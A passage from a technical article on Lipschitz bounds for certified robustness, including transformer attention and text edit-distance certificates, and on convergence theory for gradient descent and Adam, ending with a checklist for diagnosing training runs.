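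The law is harder to apply to real images because their pixels are strongly related, so d should be the number of directions in which the images vary, far smaller than the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke estimate d at between 15 and 150 for MNIST, so by the law a network would need one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10% to 90% robust accuracy at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because those experiments measured resistance to l-infinity attacks on new images rather than L on the training set.

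Their estimate for ImageNet was 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robust networks had at most about a billion. It assumes 14 million images. The usual benchmark has about 1.3 million, which would lower the estimate to between one and ten billion, a range that includes LipNeXt's two billion. Yet LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images at a radius of 1. Either the rough estimate is too low or size is not the main obstacle. The law is compatible with both explanations, because the number of parameters it gives is necessary but may not be enough for training to succeed.

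Networks without a Lipschitz constraint are also hard to make robust. According to Brau and colleagues, the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 needed 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack. The scaling law fitted to such networks levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 10²¹ so far. At small radii, then, much of the lost accuracy seems to come from the difficulty of learning a robust classifier by any method. More data and larger models reduce this loss, but they cannot eliminate it at radii large enough to change what an image shows.

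## Bounds for transformers and language models

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Self-attention, the central component of a transformer, has no global Lipschitz constant, so bounding a transformer requires either restricting its inputs or modifying its architecture.

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. A self-attention layer then computes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors for each position i:

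outputᵢ = V · (Pᵢ₁x₁ + Pᵢ₂x₂ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ).

The weights Pᵢⱼ come from applying a softmax to the scores xᵢ · (Axⱼ), one for each token j. Training sets the matrices A and V, where A is a scaled product of the query and key matrices. Most text generators use a masked version, in which each position averages only over itself and earlier positions.

### Why attention has no global constant

A linear layer multiplies every input by the same matrix. Attention computes its weights from the input and then uses them to average that same input, so the output can change faster as the token vectors get larger.

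Suppose A and V are 1 and the three tokens are the numbers 0, R and −R. The scores for the first token are all 0, so each token gets a weight of ⅓ and the first output is 0. The slope of this output with respect to the first token is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 shifts almost all the weight to the token at 100, and the output rises from 0 to nearly 100. R can be arbitrarily large, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

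*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard dot-product attention layers of any size have no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, in any lp norm. When one token is zero, the derivative of the output at that position with respect to that token contains the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Adding constant vectors to the queries and keys does not make the layer Lipschitz.

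Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. But the constant can still be too large to be useful.

### What layer normalisation adds

Transformers usually limit the size of tokens with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a token's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the tokens entering attention then lie in a ball whose radius R depends only on the learned scale and shift. With 768 entries per token, a scale of 1 and no shift, R is √768, or 27.7.

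The division causes a different problem when a token's entries are nearly equal. It turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), so the difference between the two tokens becomes a thousand times larger. As the entries shrink, this factor grows without limit. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, conclude that layer normalisation is not Lipschitz.

However, their formula omits ε, the small number that software normally adds to the variance before taking the square root. Kim and colleagues include it and prove that the Lipschitz constant is finite. In the l2 norm, with a scale of 1, this constant equals 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the common choice ε = 0.00001. Twelve such layers contribute a factor of about 10³⁰ to a product bound.

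### How local bounds grow

For n tokens of length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the l2 constant of one attention layer is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

With ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, R = 10 and n = 100, the bound is about 3,470. Doubling R roughly quadruples it, and doubling the number of tokens n multiplies it by about √2.

The √n factor appears, for example, when all positions put their full weight on the same token. Moving that token a small distance moves all n outputs by that distance, so the combined change is √n times as large. Castin and colleagues proved that some inputs reach this rate of growth at the sequence lengths used in practice. The local Lipschitz constant is much smaller at other inputs. For example, it is 1 for any n if all n tokens are identical and V is the identity matrix.

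They also measured the local constant of attention layers in two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. It grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a passage 16 times as long doubled the constant instead of quadrupling it, as √n growth would. When they constructed tokens from the layers' own weights, the constant did grow as √n. Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception on ordinary text, where its constant could grow faster than √n, apparently because its tokens also got larger in longer passages.

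The formula ignores how attention distributes its weights on a particular input. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the norm of the layer's Jacobian at an input X by

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖Mᵢ‖),

where P is the matrix of attention weights and Mᵢ is the Jacobian of the softmax for position i. If a position splits its weight equally between two tokens, ‖Mᵢ‖ is ½, the largest possible value. It is only about 0.02 for a split of 99% to 1%, and 0.01 for an equal split among 100 tokens. Attention is thus most sensitive where a small change can tip the balance between two tokens.

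Because ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n, this bound can grow faster with sequence length than Castin and colleagues' bound, which grows as √n. But Yudin and colleagues found it tighter on the vision transformers they tested, because ‖Mᵢ‖ was often small. The formula applies to a single input, whereas a certificate requires the largest value over the whole region around that input.

### Changing the architecture

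Kim and colleagues replaced the score with minus the squared distance between the two tokens, after multiplying both by the same learned matrix. In the example with R = 100, practically all of the first token's weight is then on itself, so moving it to 0.1 moves its output to 0.1. The new layer has a global bound that grows as √n · log n in the l2 norm and as log n in the l-infinity norm. The layer has a global constant only if the query and key matrices are equal.

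They tested the change on models that predict the next character of a text. With a fixed learning rate, models with ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while those with distance-based attention still trained at 18, the most that fitted on one processor. The best test losses were close, at 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.008 for distance-based attention. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, so that its Lipschitz constant was at most 1, raised the loss of a two-layer model from 1.168 to 1.246. A 16-layer model scaled the same way reached 1.029.

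LipsFormer changes more of the architecture:

- Its attention rescales queries, keys and values to a length of about 1, so that the scores depend on their directions and hardly on their sizes.
- Its normalisation subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.
- Its residual blocks compute x + αg(x), with α starting at 0.1 or 0.2, which reduces the contribution of g to the bound.
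- Its weight matrices start with a spectral norm of 1.

A LipsFormer reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57.0% for LipNeXt, but it has no comparable certificates. Qi and colleagues wanted stable training and constrained the weights only at the start of training. Their bound is also very large, because rescaling a vector to length 1 is as sensitive near zero as layer normalisation. For 128 tokens, with ε = 0.000001, a typical score multiplier of 12 and weight matrices of norm 1, their formula gives a bound of about 390 million for a single attention layer.

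### Keeping the bound throughout training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) capped the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. Their main new method is the spectral soft cap.

1. The optimiser, Muon, changes the matrix by an update whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate.
2. The cap replaces each singular value s by t = s − αs³, and then t by t + αt³.
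3. A formula sets α just high enough that the update cannot push the matrix's norm above the cap.

With α = 0.1, the cap lowers a singular value of 1 to 0.973 and barely changes one of 0.1. Unlike spectral normalisation, it acts mainly on the largest singular values. Computing it takes only matrix multiplications. The guarantee depends on Muon, because the more common optimiser AdamW does not limit the spectral norm of its updates.

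Newhouse and colleagues also removed layer normalisation and made each residual block a weighted average of its input and the new computation. The weights sum to 1 (with 24 blocks, they are 23/24 and 1/24), so a block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if the new computation's constant is at most 1. They measure a token's size by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and a sequence's size by that of its largest token. In this norm, their rescaled attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when its inputs have size at most 1.

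To bound the whole network, they first bound the size of the activations, the vectors passed between layers, and then combine the blocks' Lipschitz constants one by one. A transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in held-out Shakespeare text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned.

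They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, and predicting tokens is harder than predicting characters.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
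| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms capped at 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The same architecture without caps failed to train. With them, it matched the baseline's accuracy, but only with four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. (The LipsFormer bound uses 128, the dimension of an attention head, where Qi and colleagues' formula has the number of tokens, so it is too small for longer sequences.)

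A bound of 10²⁶⁴ has no practical use. It guarantees that the output moves by at most 1 if the input moves by at most 10⁻²⁶⁴, but the smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The bound is so large because it assumes the worst case in every block. With caps of 16, a feed-forward block could multiply the size of an activation by about 227, or by about 10 after averaging with its input. The bound for attention contains the product of two activation sizes, so it can grow a hundredfold from one block to the next. The overall bound multiplies the bounds for all the blocks.

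The largest activation in this model was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, far below what the bound allows. This is good evidence that the bound is loose, but it does not show that the true Lipschitz constant is small, since a function with a narrow range of outputs can still be steep. Sampled Jacobian norms would be more direct evidence about its size.

Anyone using the smaller bounds should recompute them from the final weights, because Newhouse and colleagues report that spectral normalisation let weight norms exceed the cap by around 10%. Their formula for feed-forward blocks also divides by 1.1289 to account for a rescaled activation function, but the rescaling already reduces that function's Lipschitz constant to 1. The extra division makes the bound of 10 about 6% too small.

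They also compared two small image classifiers, neither of them a transformer, each with about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. When they attacked 2,000 test images, the classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under larger perturbations. Its average confidence in the correct class started lower but fell more slowly. The smaller bound may have helped, but the two networks also differed in their optimiser and weight constraint.

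### What counts as a small change to text

Tokens can only be replaced, inserted or deleted, so text can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. We can still compute a certified radius around a token's embedding, because embeddings lie in a continuous space, but there might be no other token's embedding within that radius. For example, if the nearest other embedding is 1.0 away, a certified radius of 0.5 is correct but covers no text other than the original.

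Even the bound of 10 is far too large to guarantee that replacing one token leaves the model's prediction unchanged. The model's embeddings have an RMS size of 1, so two unrelated embeddings are typically about 1.4 apart, and the bound allows an RMS change of 14 in the output scores. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, like GPT-2's, that would allow one score to move by about 3,200 while the others stay fixed. To guarantee the same prediction, the top score would therefore have to lead the next by thousands. A long reply would need a separate certificate for each next-token prediction.

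As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. A small radius is at least meaningful for the inputs to vision transformers.

For text, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measure changes with an extension of the Levenshtein distance, which in its ordinary form is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. They bound each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to the extended distance, so a single pass through the network gives a number of edits that are guaranteed not to change its prediction.

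An edit distance solves the problem of empty balls, but sentences a small distance apart can still differ greatly in meaning. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now approved" into "the drug is not approved". If a classifier decides whether the drug is approved, a certificate for one edit on either sentence guarantees that the classifier gives both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

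## Judging whether training will converge

Unlike the guarantees so far, proofs that training converges rely on constants that concern the parameters, namely the gradient bound G and the smoothness constant S. Different proofs establish different senses of convergence.

### Gradient, regret and loss

The gradient can vanish at a poor solution, even in a network with just two weights in a row, f(x) = abx. If we train it on one example with input 1 and true value 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)² and its gradient is (b(ab − 1), a(ab − 1)). Both entries are zero at a = b = 0, where the loss is ½, although a = b = 1 would bring it to 0. Gradient descent converges to this poor solution if it starts at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 and takes small steps.

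Regret suits a procedure in which the loss changes at every step, for example because each step uses a new batch of data. If the losses are convex (a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph), the batches are random and the average regret vanishes, then the expected loss at the average of the parameters over the run approaches its minimum. Without convexity, this may not hold. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the example perfectly, but their average, (0, 0), does not.

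Even the lowest training loss says nothing about new data. The 1-Lipschitz network that memorised random labels had converged in that sense.

### Why a bound on the gradient is not enough

The function |θ| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its kink, so G = 1. Gradient descent with a fixed step η = 0.2, started at θ = 0.1, alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever because the gradient never shrinks. The function θ² has an unbounded gradient, 2θ, but each step multiplies θ by 1 − 2η, so gradient descent converges for every step size between 0 and 1.

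Martin Zinkevich showed in 2003 that a gradient bound is still useful for convex losses. Let g be the gradient at step t, θ* the best fixed parameters and D an upper bound on the distance from θ*.

1. One step changes the squared distance to θ* by −2η g·(θ − θ*) + η²‖g‖².
2. By convexity, g·(θ − θ*) is at least the regret for that step.
3. Adding up T steps, and using the fact that a squared distance cannot be negative, gives an average regret of at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

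With a fixed step, the second term stays the same however long training runs. When the loss is |θ| and η = 0.2, this term is 0.1, exactly the loss at which the example gets stuck. Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes the whole bound DG/√T, which approaches zero as the run gets longer. G can therefore be used to prove convergence only if the losses are convex and the steps are suitably small.

### The descent lemma

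Smoothness gives a result that needs no convexity. Suppose the gradient of the loss f has Lipschitz constant S.

1. Walk from θ to θ + d in a straight line. After a fraction s of the way, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most S·s‖d‖.
2. With an unchanging gradient, the loss would change by ∇f(θ)·d. The differences along the way add at most ½S‖d‖², so f(θ + d) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·d + ½S‖d‖². This is the descent lemma.
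3. Gradient descent takes d = −η∇f(θ), so each step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ½Sη)‖∇f(θ)‖².
4. This amount is positive as long as η is below 2/S and the gradient is not zero.
5. The loss cannot fall below its lowest value f*. After T steps from θ₀, the smallest squared gradient norm so far is therefore at most (f(θ₀) − f*) / (Tη(1 − ½Sη)).

With η = 1/S, the last bound is 2S(f(θ₀) − f*)/T. If S = 10 and the loss can fall by at most 5, the gradient norm is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 at some point in 10,000 steps, though it may be larger at the end.

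The quadratic 5θ² has S = 10, and each gradient descent step multiplies θ by 1 − 10η. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0 and θ reaches the minimum in one step. With η = 0.19, the factor is −0.9, so θ changes sign at each step but shrinks. With η = 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps θ is 117 times its starting size.

With many parameters, the direction with the highest curvature limits the step size for all of them. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the example of a quadratic with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.09 and diverges with 0.11. But at 0.09, the error in the direction with curvature 1 shrinks by only 9% per step, so reducing it a hundredfold takes 49 steps.

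The lemma's premise usually fails for neural networks. The curvature of ½(ab − 1)² grows without limit as the weights grow, so S exists only on a bounded region. The loss of a ReLU network also has kinks, where the gradient jumps, so no finite S exists on a region that contains one.

### Stationary points that are poor models

Where the lemma applies, it guarantees only that the gradient gets small. The gradient is zero at saddle points such as a = b = 0. It is also zero if every ReLU in a layer is off for all the training data, because then no small change to the earlier weights affects the output.

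Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch at each step, can do even worse and converge to a maximum of the loss. Suppose half the examples have loss ½θ² and half have loss −(3/2)θ². The average loss is −½θ², which is highest at θ = 0. With a step size of 1 and one example per batch, the first example of the first kind moves θ to 0, where both gradients are zero, so θ stays there. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) proves that SGD can fail in this way.

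Some proofs also rule out good outcomes for ordinary networks. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reviews several, including a 2025 proof by Jentzen and Riekert that SGD and similar methods can, with high probability, fail to find the lowest loss of a shallow ReLU network.

Some losses satisfy a further condition, called gradient domination, that makes a small gradient informative:

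‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ μ (f(θ) − f*)^τ,

with μ positive and τ between 0 and 1. If μ = 0.1 and τ = 1, a gradient norm of 0.01 means that the loss is within 0.1 of the lowest possible. The two-weight network violates the condition at a = b = 0. A paper that moves from "the gradient vanishes" to "the model is optimal" needs this condition or convexity.

### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues tested the step-size rule using full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from all the training data. They tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). Sharpness is the greatest curvature in any direction at the current parameters, whereas S has to cover the whole region.

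The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, a pattern called progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step just below the initial limit of about 0.32 would later have been about 350 times too large.

They then trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with step size η = 0.01. Once the sharpness reached 2/η = 200, the parameters began to oscillate more and more widely in the steepest direction, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. The loss sometimes rose for short periods but kept falling over long ones, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. In another run, when they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and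 stopped near 300.

The two-weight network can converge even when the step size is too large for the minimum it starts near. At a perfect fit its sharpness is a² + b², and with η = 0.5 the threshold 2/η is 4. Suppose training starts at a = 2.2 and b = 0.5, close to a minimum with sharpness 5.0. At first ab overshoots 1 in alternating directions, and the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.44 in seven steps. But each step also multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so the large swings bring the two weights closer in size, which lowers the sharpness. The loss then falls to zero at a minimum with sharpness 2.9. This cannot happen on a pure quadratic, because its curvature is the same everywhere.

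In this example the sharpness ends well below the threshold of 2/η, whereas in real networks it ends just below it. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that reproduces this narrow gap and proves why it arises. Parameters that bounce between two points give some intuition for the value 2/η. The gradient changes from g to −g over a step of length η‖g‖, so the average curvature along that step is exactly 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the value for training runs by adding up the changes in loss from step to step.

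Other training methods have other thresholds. With classical momentum, which adds β times the previous step to the current one, the threshold is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9. These formulas are approximate in practice. *The Road Taken* (2026) compared many optimisers and found that the ratio of the observed level to the predicted one depends heavily on the optimiser. The median ratio reached 1.62 in one case at large learning rates. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that progressive sharpening occurs only if the level at which the sharpness stabilises is above its starting value.

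Hardly anyone trains large networks on full batches, and with small batches the full-data sharpness does not settle at 2/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that full-data sharpness can be misleading because SGD follows the gradients of individual batches. Batch sharpness, the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, is more relevant. Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2024 that it stays around 2/η for SGD. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports edge-of-stability behaviour in language models of several sizes, but notes that nobody had carefully studied how well quadratic approximations work at that scale.

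Measuring S at the start of training therefore cannot guarantee that a fixed step size will stay below 2/S. Exceeding this threshold does not necessarily make training fail, and staying below it can make training slow. In one of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, training took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to stay below the threshold and 1,000 with a larger one.

### Letting the curvature vary

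Relaxed smoothness replaces the constant S with a bound on curvature that depends on the current parameters. Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed the bound S₀ + S₁‖∇f(θ)‖ in 2020. The function θ⁴ has no global S because its curvature, 12θ², is unbounded, but it satisfies the relaxed condition with S₀ = 16 and S₁ = 1.

The condition justifies gradient clipping, which shortens the step when the gradient is large. Suppose gradient descent minimizes f(θ) = θ⁴ starting from θ = 10, where the gradient is 4,000. A fixed learning rate of η = 0.01 moves θ to −30 and then to 1,050. With η = 1/(S₀ + S₁‖∇f‖), the first step has length 0.996, and θ approaches the minimum steadily.

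Vaswani, Sun and Babanezhad (2026), in *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness*, use a weaker condition, in which the curvature is at most H₀ + H₁f(θ), so it may grow with the loss. They prove a matching descent lemma for steps of length up to 1/√H₁:

f(θ + d) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·d + (H₀ + H₁f(θ))‖d‖².

Training needs small steps at the start, when the loss is high, and larger steps become safe as the loss falls. Alimisis and colleagues used this in 2025 to explain learning-rate warm-up, the common practice of starting with small steps and increasing them. Vaswani and colleagues report that Alimisis and colleagues also found some evidence that the condition holds in language-model training.

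The condition is less useful under progressive sharpening, where the curvature rises as the loss falls. H₀ must then be at least as large as the curvature at low loss, so the condition is not much better than ordinary smoothness with a large S.

### Adam's theorem and the error in it

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a close variant, and the rule η < 2/S does not carry over to Adam. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) gives each parameter its own step size. A step works as follows, where g is the latest gradient for one parameter.

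1. Update a running average of the gradients: m becomes β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
2. Update a running average of their squares: v becomes β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².
3. Enlarge both averages early in training to correct for their starting at zero.
4. Move the parameter by −αm/(√v + ε), where α is the learning rate and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The suggested settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes G and S a thousand times larger but leaves the steps almost unchanged, because m and √v grow by the same factor.

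Kingma and Ba stated that Adam's average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if

- every loss is convex,
- the gradients are bounded by some G,
- the distances between any two parameter vectors that Adam visits are bounded,
- β₁²/√β₂ is below 1, and
- α falls in proportion to 1/√t, while β₁ decays towards zero.

They noted that the analysis does not cover non-convex problems, which rules out almost all neural networks. (A study of a power converter model nevertheless relies on the theorem to argue that training converges.)

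The theorem is also false for convex losses. Reddi, Kale and Kumar gave a counterexample in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first presented in 2018), with a single parameter x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the other two, where C is greater than 2. The losses over three steps add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1.

Let C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. The slopes are 3, −1 and −1, so G = 3, and no two points are more than 2 apart. After a few rounds, v repeats the values 8.21, 1.72 and 1.07. Adam's three moves, in units of α and ignoring the edges of the interval, are then

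- −3/√8.21 = −1.05,
- 1/√1.72 = +0.76,
- 1/√1.07 = +0.97.

The total is +0.68, in the wrong direction. The large gradient raises v in the same step that Adam applies it, so Adam scales it down. By the time the small gradients arrive, v has dropped again, so Adam scales them down less. Adam ends up at x = 1, the worst point in the interval. The three losses add up to 1 there, compared with −1 at the best point, so the average regret tends to 2/3 per step. Plain gradient descent moves by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 step sizes per round and reaches the best point.

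The original proof assumed that the effective step α/√v never grows. In the example, this step grows whenever v drops.

A β₂ of 0.1 is far below the values normally used. Adam handles these slopes correctly at its default settings, and even with β₁ = 0 it goes to −1 once β₂ exceeds about 0.47. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed β₁ < √β₂, which includes the defaults, Adam fails on some other sequence of linear losses. In their experiment with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the wrong end. The average v gives most of its weight to roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, here 100, which is too few when the informative gradient appears only once every 101.

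Heilman and Mohanty closed the remaining gap in July 2026 by showing that, for every fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1, slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1 give Adam a positive average regret if δ is small enough. They extended this result to AdamW and Muon, which are widely used for language models. But the regret can be very small. At Adam's default settings, their formulas require δ to be below about 0.00005, so the average regret, 2δ/3, is below 0.00004.

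### Repairs, and proofs for Adam as it is

Reddi and colleagues' fix, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one. In the example with C = 3, it therefore divides all three gradients by nearly the same number, and x moves towards −1. Their proof of the regret bound assumes convex losses, bounded gradients, a bounded region, step sizes proportional to 1/√t and a decaying β₁.

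Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that AMSGrad's convergence proof also had a gap, because it treated changing settings as equal. They gave a corrected proof. *A new regret analysis for Adam-type algorithms* (2020) proved regret bounds that hold when β₁ is constant, as it is in practice. AMSGrad has not replaced Adam, and like SGD it can converge to a local maximum when the loss is not convex.

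*A Sufficient Condition for Convergences of Adam and RMSProp* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2018) covers non-convex losses. It assumes that S is finite, the loss is bounded below, and batch gradients are right on average and have a capped mean squared size. Its bound on the gradient at a randomly chosen step includes a term proportional to √(1 − β₂) that does not shrink with more steps, so the bound never reaches zero if β₂ is fixed. If β₂ rises as 1 − 1/t and the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the bound shrinks like (log T)/√T.

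Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that the counterexamples fix β₁ and β₂ first and then use a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those values, whereas engineers start with a problem and then choose β₁ and β₂. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed class of problems, ordinary Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem. Their proof doesn't require bounded gradients, but each batch loss must have a finite S, and the squared batch gradients must add up to at most D₁ times the squared full gradient plus D₀.

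If D₀ = 0, every batch gradient is zero wherever the full gradient is zero, as can happen when a large network fits every example. The smallest gradient in the run then tends to zero. Otherwise, the smallest gradient is only guaranteed to fall to a level that depends on D₀ and on how close β₂ is to 1.

The threshold itself is not usable as a test. The extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), requires 1 − β₂ to be at most a constant times (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵, where n is the number of batches in the dataset. With 1,000 batches, n⁵ is 10¹⁵, so the default β₂ = 0.999 meets the condition only if the constant is enormous. Zhang, Li and colleagues don't claim that the power of 5 is necessary.

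The general advice to use a larger β₂ with smaller batches, which mean a larger n, has better support. In experiments they cite on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64, 0.99 for batches of 1,024 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more.

Vaswani and colleagues prove the strongest conclusion, though only in a narrow setting. They show that the loss itself approaches its lowest value, with the gap shrinking by at least a fixed factor per step.

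| Method and settings | Losses covered | Other main conditions | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2014 theorem | convex | bounded gradients and distances; falling α and β₁ | nothing, because the theorem is false |
| AMSGrad | convex | bounded gradients and region; falling α | average regret tends to zero |
| Adam with β₂ rising to 1 | smooth, may be non-convex | bounded mean squared batch gradients; falling α | gradient at a random step tends to zero |
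| Adam with fixed, large β₂ | smooth, may be non-convex | β₂ above an unknown threshold; falling α | smallest gradient tends to zero, or to a level set by the noise |
| Full-batch Adam with fixed α | some two-layer networks | separable data, fixed output weights, smooth activation | loss tends to its lowest value |

### Setting the learning rate from a Lipschitz estimate

For linear regression, S can be computed from the training inputs, so the rule η < 2/S can be applied directly. If the loss is the squared error divided by 2n, S is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, where the matrix X holds the n training inputs. The one-weight model with input 10 has S = 100, so its step size must be below 0.02. For logistic regression, S is at most a quarter of the same eigenvalue.

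Power iteration can estimate a neural network's current sharpness without storing the Hessian H. It needs only products Hv, which software computes by differentiating the gradient along v. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients. The estimate applies only to the current parameters, so it is not a bound on S. The sharpness also changes during training. Because a smaller step lets it rise further, repeatedly resetting η to 1/sharpness may lead to ever smaller steps.

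Backtracking chooses the step size η without estimating S. By the descent lemma, any η up to 1/S lowers the loss by at least ½η‖∇f‖². One can try a step, check whether the loss fell by that much, and halve η if it did not. If S exists, the halving stops at an η of at least 1/(2S), unless the first η tried was already smaller. The test is less reliable with random batches, because a step can lower the loss on one batch and raise it on the rest.

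For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the loss after rescaling each parameter according to its √v. *Taming Curvature* (2026) gives the stability threshold for this curvature as about 38/η at β₁ = 0.9, where η is Adam's learning rate. It also speeds up power iteration enough to track the curvature in models with billions of parameters.

No fixed learning rate is safe for Adam just because S is finite. Heilman and Mohanty cite a one-dimensional example by Toint (2023) in which Adam diverges on a smooth function without noise, whatever its settings. *Sharp higher order convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2025) does prove a curvature-based limit for RMSprop, which is Adam with β₁ = 0 and no bias correction. If training starts close enough to a minimum where the curvature lies between two positive bounds, the upper one being K, RMSprop converges for learning rates below 2ε/K. With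 K = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁸, that limit is 0.000000002, half a million times smaller than Adam's usual 0.001, so the result does not explain why the usual rate works.

### A procedure for checking a run or a claim

1. Write down which quantity is supposed to converge, and whether the claim concerns the last step, the best step or an average.
2. Compare the theorem's conditions with the actual run. Check the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, β₁ and β₂, convexity, and whether the network has ReLUs. A proof for steps that fall as 1/√t does not cover a constant learning rate.
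3. Estimate the sharpness at the start and at regular intervals, and compare it with the threshold for the optimiser. With small batches, use the batch sharpness.
4. Log the largest gradient norm. G must be at least this large.
5. Log the loss and the gradient norm on the full training set or a large fixed sample, the size of the parameters, and the loss on held-out data. For Adam, also log unusually large batch gradients and how often they occur.
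6. Near the end, cut the learning rate tenfold and continue. If the loss drops noticeably, the run had not settled.
7. Repeat the run from several random starting points. Widely different final losses mean that at least some runs stopped at poor solutions.

The logs distinguish several outcomes that people often describe simply as "not converging".

| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to do |
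|---|---|---|
| The loss swings by more each time and then overflows | the step is too large for the curvature | lower the learning rate, or add warm-up or clipping |
| The loss has short spikes but falls over time, with sharpness near the threshold | edge of stability | usually nothing |
| The loss levels off and drops when the learning rate is cut | noise from the batches | reduce the learning rate gradually, or use larger batches |
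| The full gradient is close to zero and the loss is high | saddle point, poor local minimum or inactive ReLUs | restart from other weights, or change the architecture |
| Adam stalls, and rare batches have far larger gradients than the rest | v forgets the rare gradients too quickly | raise β₂ or try AMSGrad |
| The loss tends to zero while the weights keep growing | cross-entropy loss on data the network can separate | choose a stopping point using held-out data |
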